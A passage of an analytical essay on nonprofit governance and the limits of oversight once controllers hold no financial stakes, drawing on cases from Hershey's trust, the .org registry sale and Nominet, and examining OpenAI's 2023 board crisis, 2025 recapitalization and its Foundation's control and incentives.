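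*Governing* attributed much of this success to WellPoint's political blunders, including insulting an important legislator. California passed a law in 1995 based on the deal, but other states did worse. Nevada got $1.5 million for its plan because regulators hadn't valued it before letting a Colorado plan take it over. *The curious conversion of Empire Blue Cross* describes how New York's state government took the proceeds itself.

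### The case for conversion

Supporters of conversion argue that it gives an organization access to capital. It did for many weak thrifts in the 1980s, and WellPoint grew into the country's fourth-largest health insurer. But Health Net's conversion brought in only $1.5 million while committing the company to pay out $300 million. The conversion made a later sale of shares possible, but until then the company had less money to survive another bad year.

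Another argument is that shareholders make an organization more efficient. Simons (1992) explains that managers of a mutual may avoid profitable but risky projects, and that conversion gives them a reason to pursue those projects. The converted building societies had a median return on equity of 26% over three years, compared with 13.6% at those that stayed mutual. However, Shiwakoti and colleagues found no significant improvement in costs relative to income. The converted societies also had wider gaps between the interest they charged and the interest they paid, so some of the extra profit probably came from customers.

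The health plans offer only rough evidence on efficiency. Bell cites figures from California's medical association, which represents doctors, showing that the nonprofit Kaiser spent 96.8% of its revenue on care in 1995, while the newly converted Blue Cross plan spent 73%. Kaiser employs its own doctors and runs its own hospitals, so the two plans are not closely comparable.

The best argument for conversion is the money it leaves to charity. *Health Philanthropy*, from the USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy, reports that California's health-care conversions created more than 20 foundations with over $7 billion between them. A foundation with $3.2 billion that gives away 5% a year can spend $160 million on clinics and public health. Even a low price may be better for charity than no sale. In the Los Angeles Times' *Aches and Pains for HMOs*, a state official said that critics of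 Foundation Health's $10.6 million conversion in 1984 ignored this. By mid-1985 the charity's share had grown to more than $50 million, none of which it would have had if the plan had stayed nonprofit.

This argument is strongest when a nonprofit has drifted so far that it already behaves like its commercial rivals. The public then loses little when it converts, and a full price funds a new charity to pursue the old purpose. But if a nonprofit exists to decide how people use a powerful technology, no endowment can make up for losing that control. In OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization, the nonprofit's right to appoint directors therefore mattered as much as its shares.

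## Who can overrule controllers when there are no owners

For years, California's health plans converted to for-profit companies cheaply, until a new commissioner decided to reopen the largest case. The argument's fifth premise is that someone like him can correct controllers when they fail. In an ordinary company, shareholders can vote the directors out, sue them or sell their shares. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff 2008) explains that votes and lawsuits are weak checks because a shareholder who pays for either gets only a small part of the benefit, which is shared among all shareholders. Selling works better because it makes takeovers possible. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it lacks the best of the three checks.

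### Who can step in

In the United States, the main overseer of a charity is the state's attorney general, who is usually an elected politician. She can investigate the charity and ask a court to block a deal or remove trustees, but nobody can force her to. Most attorneys general assign few or no lawyers to charities, and scandals in the press prompt more investigations than charities' annual reports do. Fraud against donors is an easy cause for them to take up. NASCO's *Annual Report on State Enforcement and Regulation* (2026), from the association of state charity regulators, describes how 19 states and the Federal Trade Commission stopped a car-donation business that had raised more than $45 million for breast cancer screening and spent $126,815 of it on screening. Attorneys general sometimes also challenge the trustees of rich charities. Delaware's has sued the trustees of the Alfred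 I. duPont Testamentary Trust for breach of trust, according to Analysis Group (2026), a consultancy working for her side.

A judge can cancel a transaction or appoint new trustees, as one in Delaware did at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. But a judge can act only when someone with standing, the legal right to sue, brings a case, and standing usually requires a personal interest in the matter. The beneficiaries named in a private trust have that interest and can sue a trustee who cheats them. A charitable trust serves a purpose instead, and the law treats the people it helps as a means of benefiting the public. A pupil at a charity school therefore cannot normally sue over how the school's trustees invest.

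Donors traditionally lack standing to sue a charity because they have given their money away, and members of the public lack it because none of them has more at stake than anyone else. These rules protect charities from being sued by anyone who dislikes their decisions, but they often leave the attorney general as the only possible plaintiff. By 2008 almost half the states also let a donor who had set up a charitable trust sue, and a handful let private individuals pursue cases that the attorney general had declined. Letting donors sue does little to restrain the controllers of an old foundation whose founder is dead.

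Denmark's foundation regulator enforces the law but does not judge how well directors perform. It can dismiss them for gross violations, but Hansmann and Thomsen explain that these do not include poor management or low profits. The regulator can therefore do nothing if directors let a good company decline for twenty years. This limit makes sense because foundations control so much of Danish business that an official who could dismiss their directors for disappointing results would have enormous power.

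A founder can also let an outside body choose the directors, as the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences does at the Carlsberg Foundation. The Academy can replace a director when her term ends without proving that she did anything wrong. It has much less influence between appointments, and scholars aren't obviously qualified to judge a beer company. They also have an interest in the brewery's profits, because the foundation spends its dividends on research. That interest is fairly harmless, but it might make them slow to object to a plan to make the brewery bigger and richer. The Academy also elects its own members, so a self-selecting group still chooses the board, though that group is larger than the board and has other work to do.

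Members of an association or a mutual have the power closest to that of shareholders, because they can often call a meeting and dismiss the board. But turnout is low, as the credit union conversions showed. Employees usually have less formal power. In Denmark and Germany they elect some directors of large companies, but rarely enough to outvote the controlling owner. They can also protest or resign. But employees want to protect their jobs, which may have little to do with the charity's purpose.

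### Hershey's trustees try to sell

Milton Hershey, a chocolate maker with no children, founded a school for orphan boys in Pennsylvania with his wife in 1909. In 1918 he gave the school's trust his shares in the Hershey company, then worth $60 million. By 2002 the trust had about a third of the company's shares and 77% of the votes. Those shares made up 57% of the trust's $5.8 billion in assets, so a long slump in the chocolate business could have badly hurt the school. According to press reports that Klick and Sitkoff cite, the attorney general's office urged the trustees to diversify in December 2001.

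On July 25, 2002, the Wall Street Journal reported that the trustees planned to sell the company. Its share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 that day. People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs and organized a campaign called "Derail the Sale". The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, came out against the sale within a week and went to court on August 12.

The two sides disagreed about whom the trust was for. Fisher's office conceded that the trust had too much money in one company. But it argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of any charitable trust, so the trustees could not enrich a school by harming a town. The trustees replied that a charity benefits the public by achieving its purpose. Their deed named the school as that purpose, did not mention the town or the company's workers, and gave them full power over investments. Legal experts told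 newspapers that the trustees would probably win on appeal. On September 4, a day after the hearing, the judge temporarily blocked the sale. He found that a buyer would probably cut jobs and that the school already had more income than it needed.

The trustees met on September 17 to consider the bids. Wrigley, the chewing-gum maker, offered $12.5 billion, or $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. The chairman of the trustees had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. After ten hours, the trustees voted ten to seven to refuse every bid, and the next day the share price fell from $73.81 to $65. Ten of the seventeen trustees soon agreed to leave, including all seven who had voted to continue the sale.

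Fisher ran advertisements claiming that he had saved more than 6,000 jobs, but he lost the election. Pennsylvania also changed its law. Trustees who want to sell control of a listed company that a founder gave them must now notify the attorney general and the company's employees in the state. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove that the sale is necessary.

At Hershey, the trustees tried to give up control of a large company, and the overseer made them keep it. People usually worry about the opposite, that trustees will cling to power and no overseer will stop them.

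### What the blocked sale cost the school

Klick and Sitkoff estimated the cost from Hershey's share price. On the day the news broke, the shares rose 25.5% more than the movement of the overall stock market would predict. The company was worth $10.7 billion that evening, and Klick and Sitkoff took 25.5% of that value to conclude that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion. The trust's part of this loss was roughly $850 million.

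These figures are too high. The 25.5% is a rise from the previous day's price, so it should apply to that day's value of about $8.5 billion. The loss is then about $2.2 billion for all shareholders and $700 million for the trust. Even if Fisher did save 6,000 jobs, each one cost the school's trust about $117,000. In 2007 the company announced layoffs and plant closings anyway.

Klick and Sitkoff also concluded that the trustees had been poor owners. If the trustees had already been making the managers run the company well, the prospect of a new owner should not have raised the share price so much. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that this is one incident at one company, and that Hershey's shares strongly outperformed both its industry and the Dow Jones Industrial Average over the four years around the attempted sale and over a period of at least 35 years.

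Both sides can be right because they are measuring different things. Buyers often pay 20% to 40% above the market price even for well-run companies, because they expect to save money by combining two businesses or want a bigger one. A jump of 25% is therefore weak evidence that the trustees had neglected Hershey, but much better evidence that the school could have had more money, since the trustees could have collected the higher price whatever the buyer's reasons. Keeping the company did not ruin the trust, which has about $23.6 billion according to *In 1918, Milton Hershey Quietly Put About $60 Million In Stock* (Tiarsmith, 2026). That is about four times what it had in 2002, though American share prices rose faster.

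### Four settlements in 22 years

Attorneys general were much slower to react when Hershey's trustees spent money on things that few people noticed. In 2006 the trust paid $12 million for a money-losing golf course near the school. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Settlement ends Hershey Trust probe* (2013) reported that this was two to three times the value in an appraisal the trust company had commissioned. The trust then spent $5 million on a clubhouse with a bar and restaurant. It said it wanted the land as a buffer to keep students safe. The sellers were local investors, including the Hershey company's chief executive at the time, according to KSL's *Attorney general's office wants Hershey School board changes*.

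Attorney General Tom Corbett did not open an investigation of the Hershey Trust until October 2010, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *New PA Attorney General Must Put an End to Hershey Trust Scandals*. The board's chairman, LeRoy Zimmerman, was a former attorney general from Corbett's party, and he earned about $500,000 a year from three Hershey boards. In 2012, while the investigation continued, Zimmerman's son-in-law ran for attorney general, according to *Pa. Attorney General Clears Hershey Trust*. He lost to Kathleen Kane, a Democrat.

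The Nation's *Hershey’s Charity for Children Became GOP Slush Fund* argued that Corbett's investigation lacked zeal. But Kane, from the other party, also cleared the board. Her office decided in 2013 that the trust had paid a fair market price for the golf course, despite the lower appraisal. It found the trustees' pay excessive, however, according to the Daily Herald. Under the resulting settlement, directors of the trust company would receive $30,000 a year plus $4,500 for each long meeting, and have to fly coach.

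The trustees were soon fighting one another. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Critics assail Kane's latest attempt to reform the Hershey School board* (2016) reported that they had spent more than $4 million on law firms in about a year, largely to investigate each other. They paid $650,000 to investigate one trustee whose son had received a summer internship worth about $13,000 from one of the trust's money managers, and the law firm found that the trustee had not broken the conflict-of-interest rules.

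Kane reached another settlement in July 2016, which did not require the trustees to repay the legal fees. Her deputy had to sign it because she was awaiting a criminal trial and her law license was suspended. The settlement limited trustees to ten years in office. The trust had promised the same limit in 1994, yet two of the five trustees who now had to leave had served since 2001. The settlement also set directors' pay at $110,000 a year, nearly four times the 2013 retainer, though without the same meeting fees.

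Former pupils had been complaining about the trustees since the 1990s. Some had the knowledge and persistence that the attorneys general lacked, but in 2006 Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that their association had no standing to sue. The court called their concern "real and commendable" but said it was no substitute for an actual interest, according to the Capital Research Center. Federal limits on business holdings did not provide a check either. Congress imposed them on foundations in 1969, but Hershey's trust is exempt under an exception that Klick and Sitkoff think Congress wrote partly for it.

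### A contract stops the .org sale

Many charities use website addresses ending in .org. Public Interest Registry, a nonprofit subsidiary of the nonprofit Internet Society, has managed these addresses since 2003. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.13 billion (Murphy, 2020, *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). The Internet Society's leaders had no shares to sell, but the sale would have given their organization a large endowment. There were 10.5 million .org addresses, so raising the annual fee by a dollar could bring the buyer another $10.5 million a year. Many charities would pay the increase rather than give up an address their supporters knew.

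Charities could protest the sale but had no vote on it. ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates internet names, could stop it because its contract with the registry required it to approve any change of control. According to ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings*, it requested more information three times between December 2019 and April 2020, and its board could read answers that the public could not. On April 15, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, wrote to ICANN, urging it to refuse. ICANN refused on April 30, four days before its deadline, saying that the sale would create "unacceptable uncertainty" about the registry's future.

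ICANN's directors had no financial stake in the decision, but they had reasons to worry about their organization. Domain Name Wire (2020) suggested that ICANN may have compared the risk of fighting Ethos in court with the risk of fighting Becerra. Ethos warned of a "dangerous precedent". The warning had some merit, because a private body with no owners had blocked a sale worth more than a billion dollars based on its own view of the public interest. But the registry had agreed in advance that ICANN would have this power, and ICANN examined the deal much more thoroughly than the Pennsylvania court had examined Hershey's. ICANN also offered to consider a new request if a court in Pennsylvania approved the registry's conversion into a for-profit company.

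### Nominet's members dismiss their leaders

Nominet, the nonprofit company that manages .uk addresses, had 2,564 voting members in 2021, many of them businesses that sell those addresses to the public. Simon Blackler, who ran a web-hosting company, led a campaign to dismiss five directors, including the chair and the chief executive. The campaigners complained that executive pay had risen while gifts to charity had fallen. The chair acknowledged in Wood (2021), *Message from the Nominet Board*, that Nominet's bylaws required the board to hold a vote, but he argued that dismissing half the board would destabilize the company.

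The members voted on March 22, less than six weeks after his message. Civica Election Services' *Report of Voting* (2021) records 52.74% for dismissal and 47.26% against, with 53.5% of members taking part. The chief executive had stood down the day before, and the other four directors lost their seats immediately.

Nominet members with more addresses have more votes, up to 3% of the total. Murphy (2021), in *Motion to fire five Nominet directors passes in tight vote*, thought a few large companies had decided the outcome. One member with the maximum number of votes could have reversed it by changing sides. But the motion would also have passed with one vote per member, by 740 to 632.

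Many of the members buy .uk addresses from Nominet and resell them, so they gain from low fees whether or not they pass the savings on. The people who use the addresses cannot vote unless they are members. The members' power had limits. Two of the dismissed directors kept their executive jobs, according to Nominet. *The Predictable Response of Nominet to last week's EGM*, a post on an industry forum, complained that the remaining board was obstructing the campaign's choice of a new chair.

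### Speed, information and motive

| Case | Who stepped in | How quickly | What they had to go on | Their own interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey's planned sale | Attorney general, through a local court | 41 days from the news to the injunction | The trustees' plan, but no final bids | He was running for governor |
| Hershey's golf course | Two attorneys general | Four years to start, about seven to settle | An investigation of more than two years | Political ties to the board's chairman, in the first one's case |
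| .org | ICANN, under pressure from California's attorney general | Less than six months | Three rounds of answers, some confidential | Avoiding lawsuits and trouble with the attorney general |
| Nominet | Members | Less than six weeks from the chair's message to the vote | Arguments from the campaign and the board | Many buy addresses from Nominet |

Overseers moved quickly when they had one large, public event to respond to. Fisher could read about the sale on the front page of the Wall Street Journal, but the golf course attracted little attention until reporters looked into it. Speed did not make the decisions better. The judge in Pennsylvania stopped the sale before seeing Wrigley's promise to keep the factories open, while ICANN took months and knew far more about what it was refusing.

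An overseer with a personal interest can still be a good one if that interest fits the organization's purpose. Someone who cared nothing about Nominet's fees or reputation would be unlikely to have spent weeks campaigning against its board. Fisher's interest was a poorer fit, because he needed the votes of adults in central Pennsylvania and the trust existed for children at a boarding school.

Gradual power-seeking is the hardest kind for any of these overseers to catch. A sale usually needs somebody's consent, or at least attracts attention. But a controller who takes over a supplier one year and drops an independent director the next may never need permission or break a law that a regulator enforces. Members or an appointing body could replace her without proving wrongdoing, but most Danish foundations that own companies have neither.

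## OpenAI: a nonprofit in control of a company worth hundreds of billions

OpenAI's nonprofit directors fill their own vacancies, so nobody outside the board can replace them, as is the case at most Danish foundations. They control a company that was worth $852 billion by mid-2026, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI is close to a direct test of the argument for removing financial stakes, but a messy one, because people with a lot of money at stake have worked alongside its controllers since 2019.

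### How the stakes came back

OpenAI (2017) told California's charity regulator that it had incorporated in Delaware in December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, so no one could own shares in it. According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, OpenAI's articles of incorporation rule out "the private gain of any person" and give its purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

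Donors gave much less than this work turned out to cost, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could become $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Employees also received a share of the profits. The founders saw the danger in this and allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes. Those directors could not vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

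In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control and leave the nonprofit to run charitable programs. The attorneys general of California and Delaware resisted, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. On October 28, 2025, it completed a different reorganization, known as the recapitalization, in which the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The table draws on OpenAI's *Our structure* and the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee.

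| | 2015 | 2019 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the nonprofit controlled | The whole organization | The subsidiary's management | Appointment of the company's directors, and safety decisions |
| Who could profit | Nobody | Investors and employees, up to a cap | All shareholders, without a cap |
| The nonprofit's financial stake | None | About 2% (as reported in 2023), plus all profits above the caps | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
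| Other holders | None | Microsoft, other investors and employees | Microsoft about 27%, other investors and current and former employees 47% |

The nonprofit's share rose from about 2% to 26%, but it lost its claim to the profits above the caps. Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion and the nonprofit was entitled to 2% of profits below that level. If the company eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would get $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. If it paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get about $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. OpenAI has not published the real caps, so outsiders cannot tell whether the nonprofit made a good trade.

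The change also altered the financial incentives of investors and the nonprofit. Investors who had reached the profit cap gained nothing from further growth, but as shareholders they gain from any increase in the company's value. The nonprofit previously stood to receive little unless OpenAI became extremely profitable, and it now has a large financial interest in ordinary commercial success.

Microsoft can't appoint directors, but it has influence through its contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verified that OpenAI had built AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Under the old structure, Microsoft's rights excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept AGI off the market. Not For Private Gain regards the loss of that power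 as serious because governing AGI was the reason for having a nonprofit.

This record is evidence against the fourth premise, that the arrangement lasts once the asset becomes very valuable. OpenAI removed the limits on private gain ten years after its founding, when they had begun to matter. OpenAI's leaders had also proposed to end the nonprofit's control, and the attorneys general preserved part of it.

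### What Sam Altman holds

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still owns no shares in it directly. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, reported in October that he has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. His salary was about $76,000 in 2023. The board discussed giving him equity in 2024, but the recapitalization gave him none. The press had reported a figure of 7%, which would be worth about $60 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, but OpenAI's chairman said the board had not discussed that figure.

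Altman's outside investments are much larger. The Wall Street Journal estimated in 2024 that they were worth at least $2.8 billion, spread over more than 400 companies, some of which did business with OpenAI or hoped to. He held about 8.7% of the social media company Reddit when it listed in March 2024. Two months later OpenAI agreed to license Reddit's content. Reddit's shares rose by about 10% the next day, which would have added tens of millions of dollars to the value of a stake that size. OpenAI said that another executive had led the negotiations and that its independent directors had approved the deal.

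Those are sensible precautions, and they may well have produced a fair price, but Altman kept the gain. The second premise requires the law to actually remove the controller's personal stake, and OpenAI's structure kept Altman from owning a stake in the company while still letting him own stakes in its partners.

Altman told Vanity Fair, whose parent company has a content deal with OpenAI, that turning down equity had been a mistake. He said it was a "big trust-destroying thing" because most people don't think about the world that way. Hansmann's theory of nonprofits predicts that giving up profits wins trust, but it concerns customers who fear that a seller will cheat them. When someone runs an enormously valuable company for years for almost no pay, people may reasonably ask what else he wants from it.

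The interviewer asked whether his motive was power, and Altman replied that this "would be closer to true". He said that no other job was as interesting or had as much impact, and that he hoped to be remembered for it. Whether readers see this as ambition for the mission or as a wish to decide things for other people, owning shares would neither create nor remove the motive. That counts against the first premise, that controllers misuse organizations mainly for money.

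### The dismissal in November 2023

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outsiders without equity. On November 17 the outsiders and Sutskever, who did have a financial interest in OpenAI, dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and explained very little else.

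Toner gave more reasons in a 2024 interview. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's venture fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection, and OpenAI said he had no financial interest in the fund. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. The memo relied heavily on material from one other executive.

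If Toner is right, Altman kept his overseers from finding out what he was doing, which is the strongest of the three signs of power-seeking. He could have done everything she complained about without being after money.

The directors had the legal authority to remove Altman, but their decision lasted only four days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, himself a director, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board resigned. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. He came back as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

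Many of the people who brought Sam Altman back had money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. An employee hoping to sell $2 million of shares could lose all of it if the company fell apart. The directors did not face such a loss, and according to the employees' letter, they told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

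Toner and McCauley later argued in The Economist that OpenAI's experience showed that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. That pressure explains the employees' behavior reasonably well, but so does the simpler fact that the board had dismissed a popular leader without telling his staff why. The employees' letter accused the directors of incompetence, and they might have revolted even if none of them had a financial stake in the company. Because almost every employee had both a financial and a personal reason to want Altman back, the episode cannot show which mattered more.

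The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the firm attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. It concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the directors who oversaw it had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. The finding is also less favorable to Altman than it may sound, because a board that cannot trust what its chief executive tells it will struggle to oversee the company, including its work on safety.

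The directors were ready to risk a company worth $86 billion, as the third premise suggests people with no money in it would be. Their willingness to act is encouraging for the argument about financial stakes, but the result is not. OpenAI's value lay mostly in employees who could leave and in computers that Microsoft supplied. A foundation that controls a brewery still has the brewery after dismissing its chief executive, but OpenAI's directors found that their votes gave them little power over people who could rebuild the business elsewhere.

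According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Altman's dismissal and return also set off the effort to restructure OpenAI. So the attempt to take away the nonprofit's power was a response to the one time it used that power in full.

### Control without having to own anything

The Foundation now controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N stock, which it holds in addition to its 26% stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the holder of this stock has the sole right to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, issue shares that carry votes in board elections.

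*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) points out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board. It would then resemble the partnership that controls Bosch with almost none of the equity.

If the Foundation sold its shares, it would lose some control over the board as well as any future profits. Not For Private Gain notes that the company's other shareholders can also dismiss directors, by a vote of two-thirds of all shares, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. As long as the Foundation holds 26% and opposes a dismissal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares must vote for it, which is impossible without Microsoft. If the Foundation sold all its shares, the other shareholders would need only two-thirds of theirs. The Foundation could still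 name the replacements, but shareholders could keep dismissing directors they disliked.

The Foundation's directors may also give up the Class N shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles forbid it to give up control of the drug maker, whereas the California memorandum leaves the decision to OpenAI's nonprofit board. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. That is a short time to judge the sale of such a company, given that ICANN took more than five months to review the proposed sale of the .org registry. However, the 21 days begin only when the attorney general has all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. He would still have to persuade a court to stop the deal.

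Both attorneys general have a continuing role. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". Under the California agreement, members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company executives every quarter. The company must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year. The meetings address a weakness in oversight that let Hershey's trustees spend freely for years, because the office doesn't have to wait for newspapers to report a scandal.

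California's attorney general appears to be using his powers. Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations. They reported in July 2026 that his office, replying to a public records request, had confirmed it was investigating OpenAI. They did not say what the investigation was about.

### Who can stop a release

The strongest of the new conditions requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on matters of safety and security. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

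Whether the committee would do so depends on how decisions reach it. According to Stokel-Walker, a group of OpenAI staff assesses each model's risks, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can step in, but its few part-time directors have to notice a problem that the company's own experts missed or accepted. Not For Private Gain therefore urged the Foundation to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts. It also objected that the committee's exact powers are in a document OpenAI has not published, and that the duty to put the mission first does not clearly cover matters like lobbying.

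The larger weakness is that the Foundation's directors mostly oversee themselves. When the recapitalization closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. In 2024 the committee's other members were D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all of whom later took seats on both boards.

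OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success moving together. Evidence from Denmark partly supports this, since companies there did badly when their boards shared no members with the foundation's. But the companies did best when insiders made up no more than a quarter of the foundation's board, and at OpenAI they made up seven-eighths. Denmark's foundation-owned banks, some of which failed, had the same sort of overlap.

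Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But she worries about the shared directors because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also stressed that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI governs itself when it has to disclose so little.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further and called the nonprofit's control "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The directors of 2023 would surely disagree, because they tried to impose something, at great personal sacrifice, and failed. Weissman's criticism fits the present board better, because its members would have to overrule decisions they helped make in their other role.

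Bracy and Aguilar make nearly the opposite complaint. They asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock listings, to make OpenAI warn investors that a charity with a duty to put its mission first could override their interests at any time. The two criticisms are compatible if the Foundation has great legal power that it rarely uses. Shareholders would then face a small chance of a large, unexpected loss, while the public would get little day-to-day protection.

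OpenAI had a year to reduce the overlap. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI, to its board. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment satisfies Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to serve only the nonprofit. Read literally, that means someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025 had to leave the company's board, and adding Christiano would not be enough. Even so, an expert with no vote at the company is probably a better check than a former company director would be.

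### The pull of $167 billion

At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to acquire more, for a total of about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, one of the richest American charities, has about a sixth as much. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, roughly 0.02% of its holdings.

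That last figure makes the Foundation look worse than it probably deserves. It had held the shares for only two months and could not easily sell them, because the company is private. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI, though Not For Private Gain observed that it gave no timetable.

The promise also gives the directors a reason other than personal gain to care about the share price. Suppose the safety committee is considering a three-month delay to a model's release that would reduce the company's value by 2%. The Foundation's shares would lose $2.8 billion in value, about 68 times what the Foundation gave away in 2025. The directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests in a safety decision. But a director who believes that $2.8 billion of medical research would save many lives could count those lives as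 part of the mission, and the rule would then do much less to restrain that director.

The Foundation's directors cannot take the company's profits, but the Foundation's own stake can give even public-spirited directors a reason to act as greedy ones would. American hospitals suggest that this danger is real. Directors of nonprofit hospitals cannot take the profits either, yet these hospitals raise prices about as much as for-profit ones when they gain market power.

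The Foundation's warrant, which gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, may make this worse. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the Foundation to favor speed over caution. The effect on any one release is probably small, since the warrant depends only on the price after 15 years, which a three-month delay in 2027 might not change. A better reason for concern is that the warrant rewards gambling. Suppose a cautious plan is sure to multiply the share price by eight, while a risky one has an even chance of multiplying it by 16 or reducing it to nothing. The Foundation's ordinary shares are worth the same on average under both plans, but the warrant can pay only under the risky one. Shareholders of American thrifts had a similar incentive to gamble.

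The Foundation could reduce the financial pull by gradually selling shares and investing elsewhere. The trustees of Howard Hughes's institute sold Hughes Aircraft partly because all of the charity's wealth was in one company. OpenAI's Foundation is better placed than they were, because its Class N shares would let it sell without losing the right to choose the board. A sale would make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors, and the Foundation would miss any later rise in price. Still, a director deciding whether to halt a release would think more clearly if the charity's money were invested elsewhere.

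Individual directors may also have their own interests. The company's board must have a majority of independent directors, but the board judges who is independent. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, also runs Sierra, a company that sells AI customer-service agents. He has said he will recuse himself when the two companies' interests conflict.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million before he left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI for breaking a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping. Musk wanted a court to undo the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion to a charitable trust, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

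On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyer called the verdict "substantive", saying it meant Musk had held back his claims until he could use them against a competitor. Musk's lawyer said he planned to appeal. The judge suggested this would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact and plenty of evidence supported the jury's answer.

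The dispute over timing shows how hard it is to challenge gradual mission drift in court, because by the time there is much harm to point to, it may be too late to sue. Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. OpenAI argued that the deadline had passed long ago, since his direct donations ended in 2017 and the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

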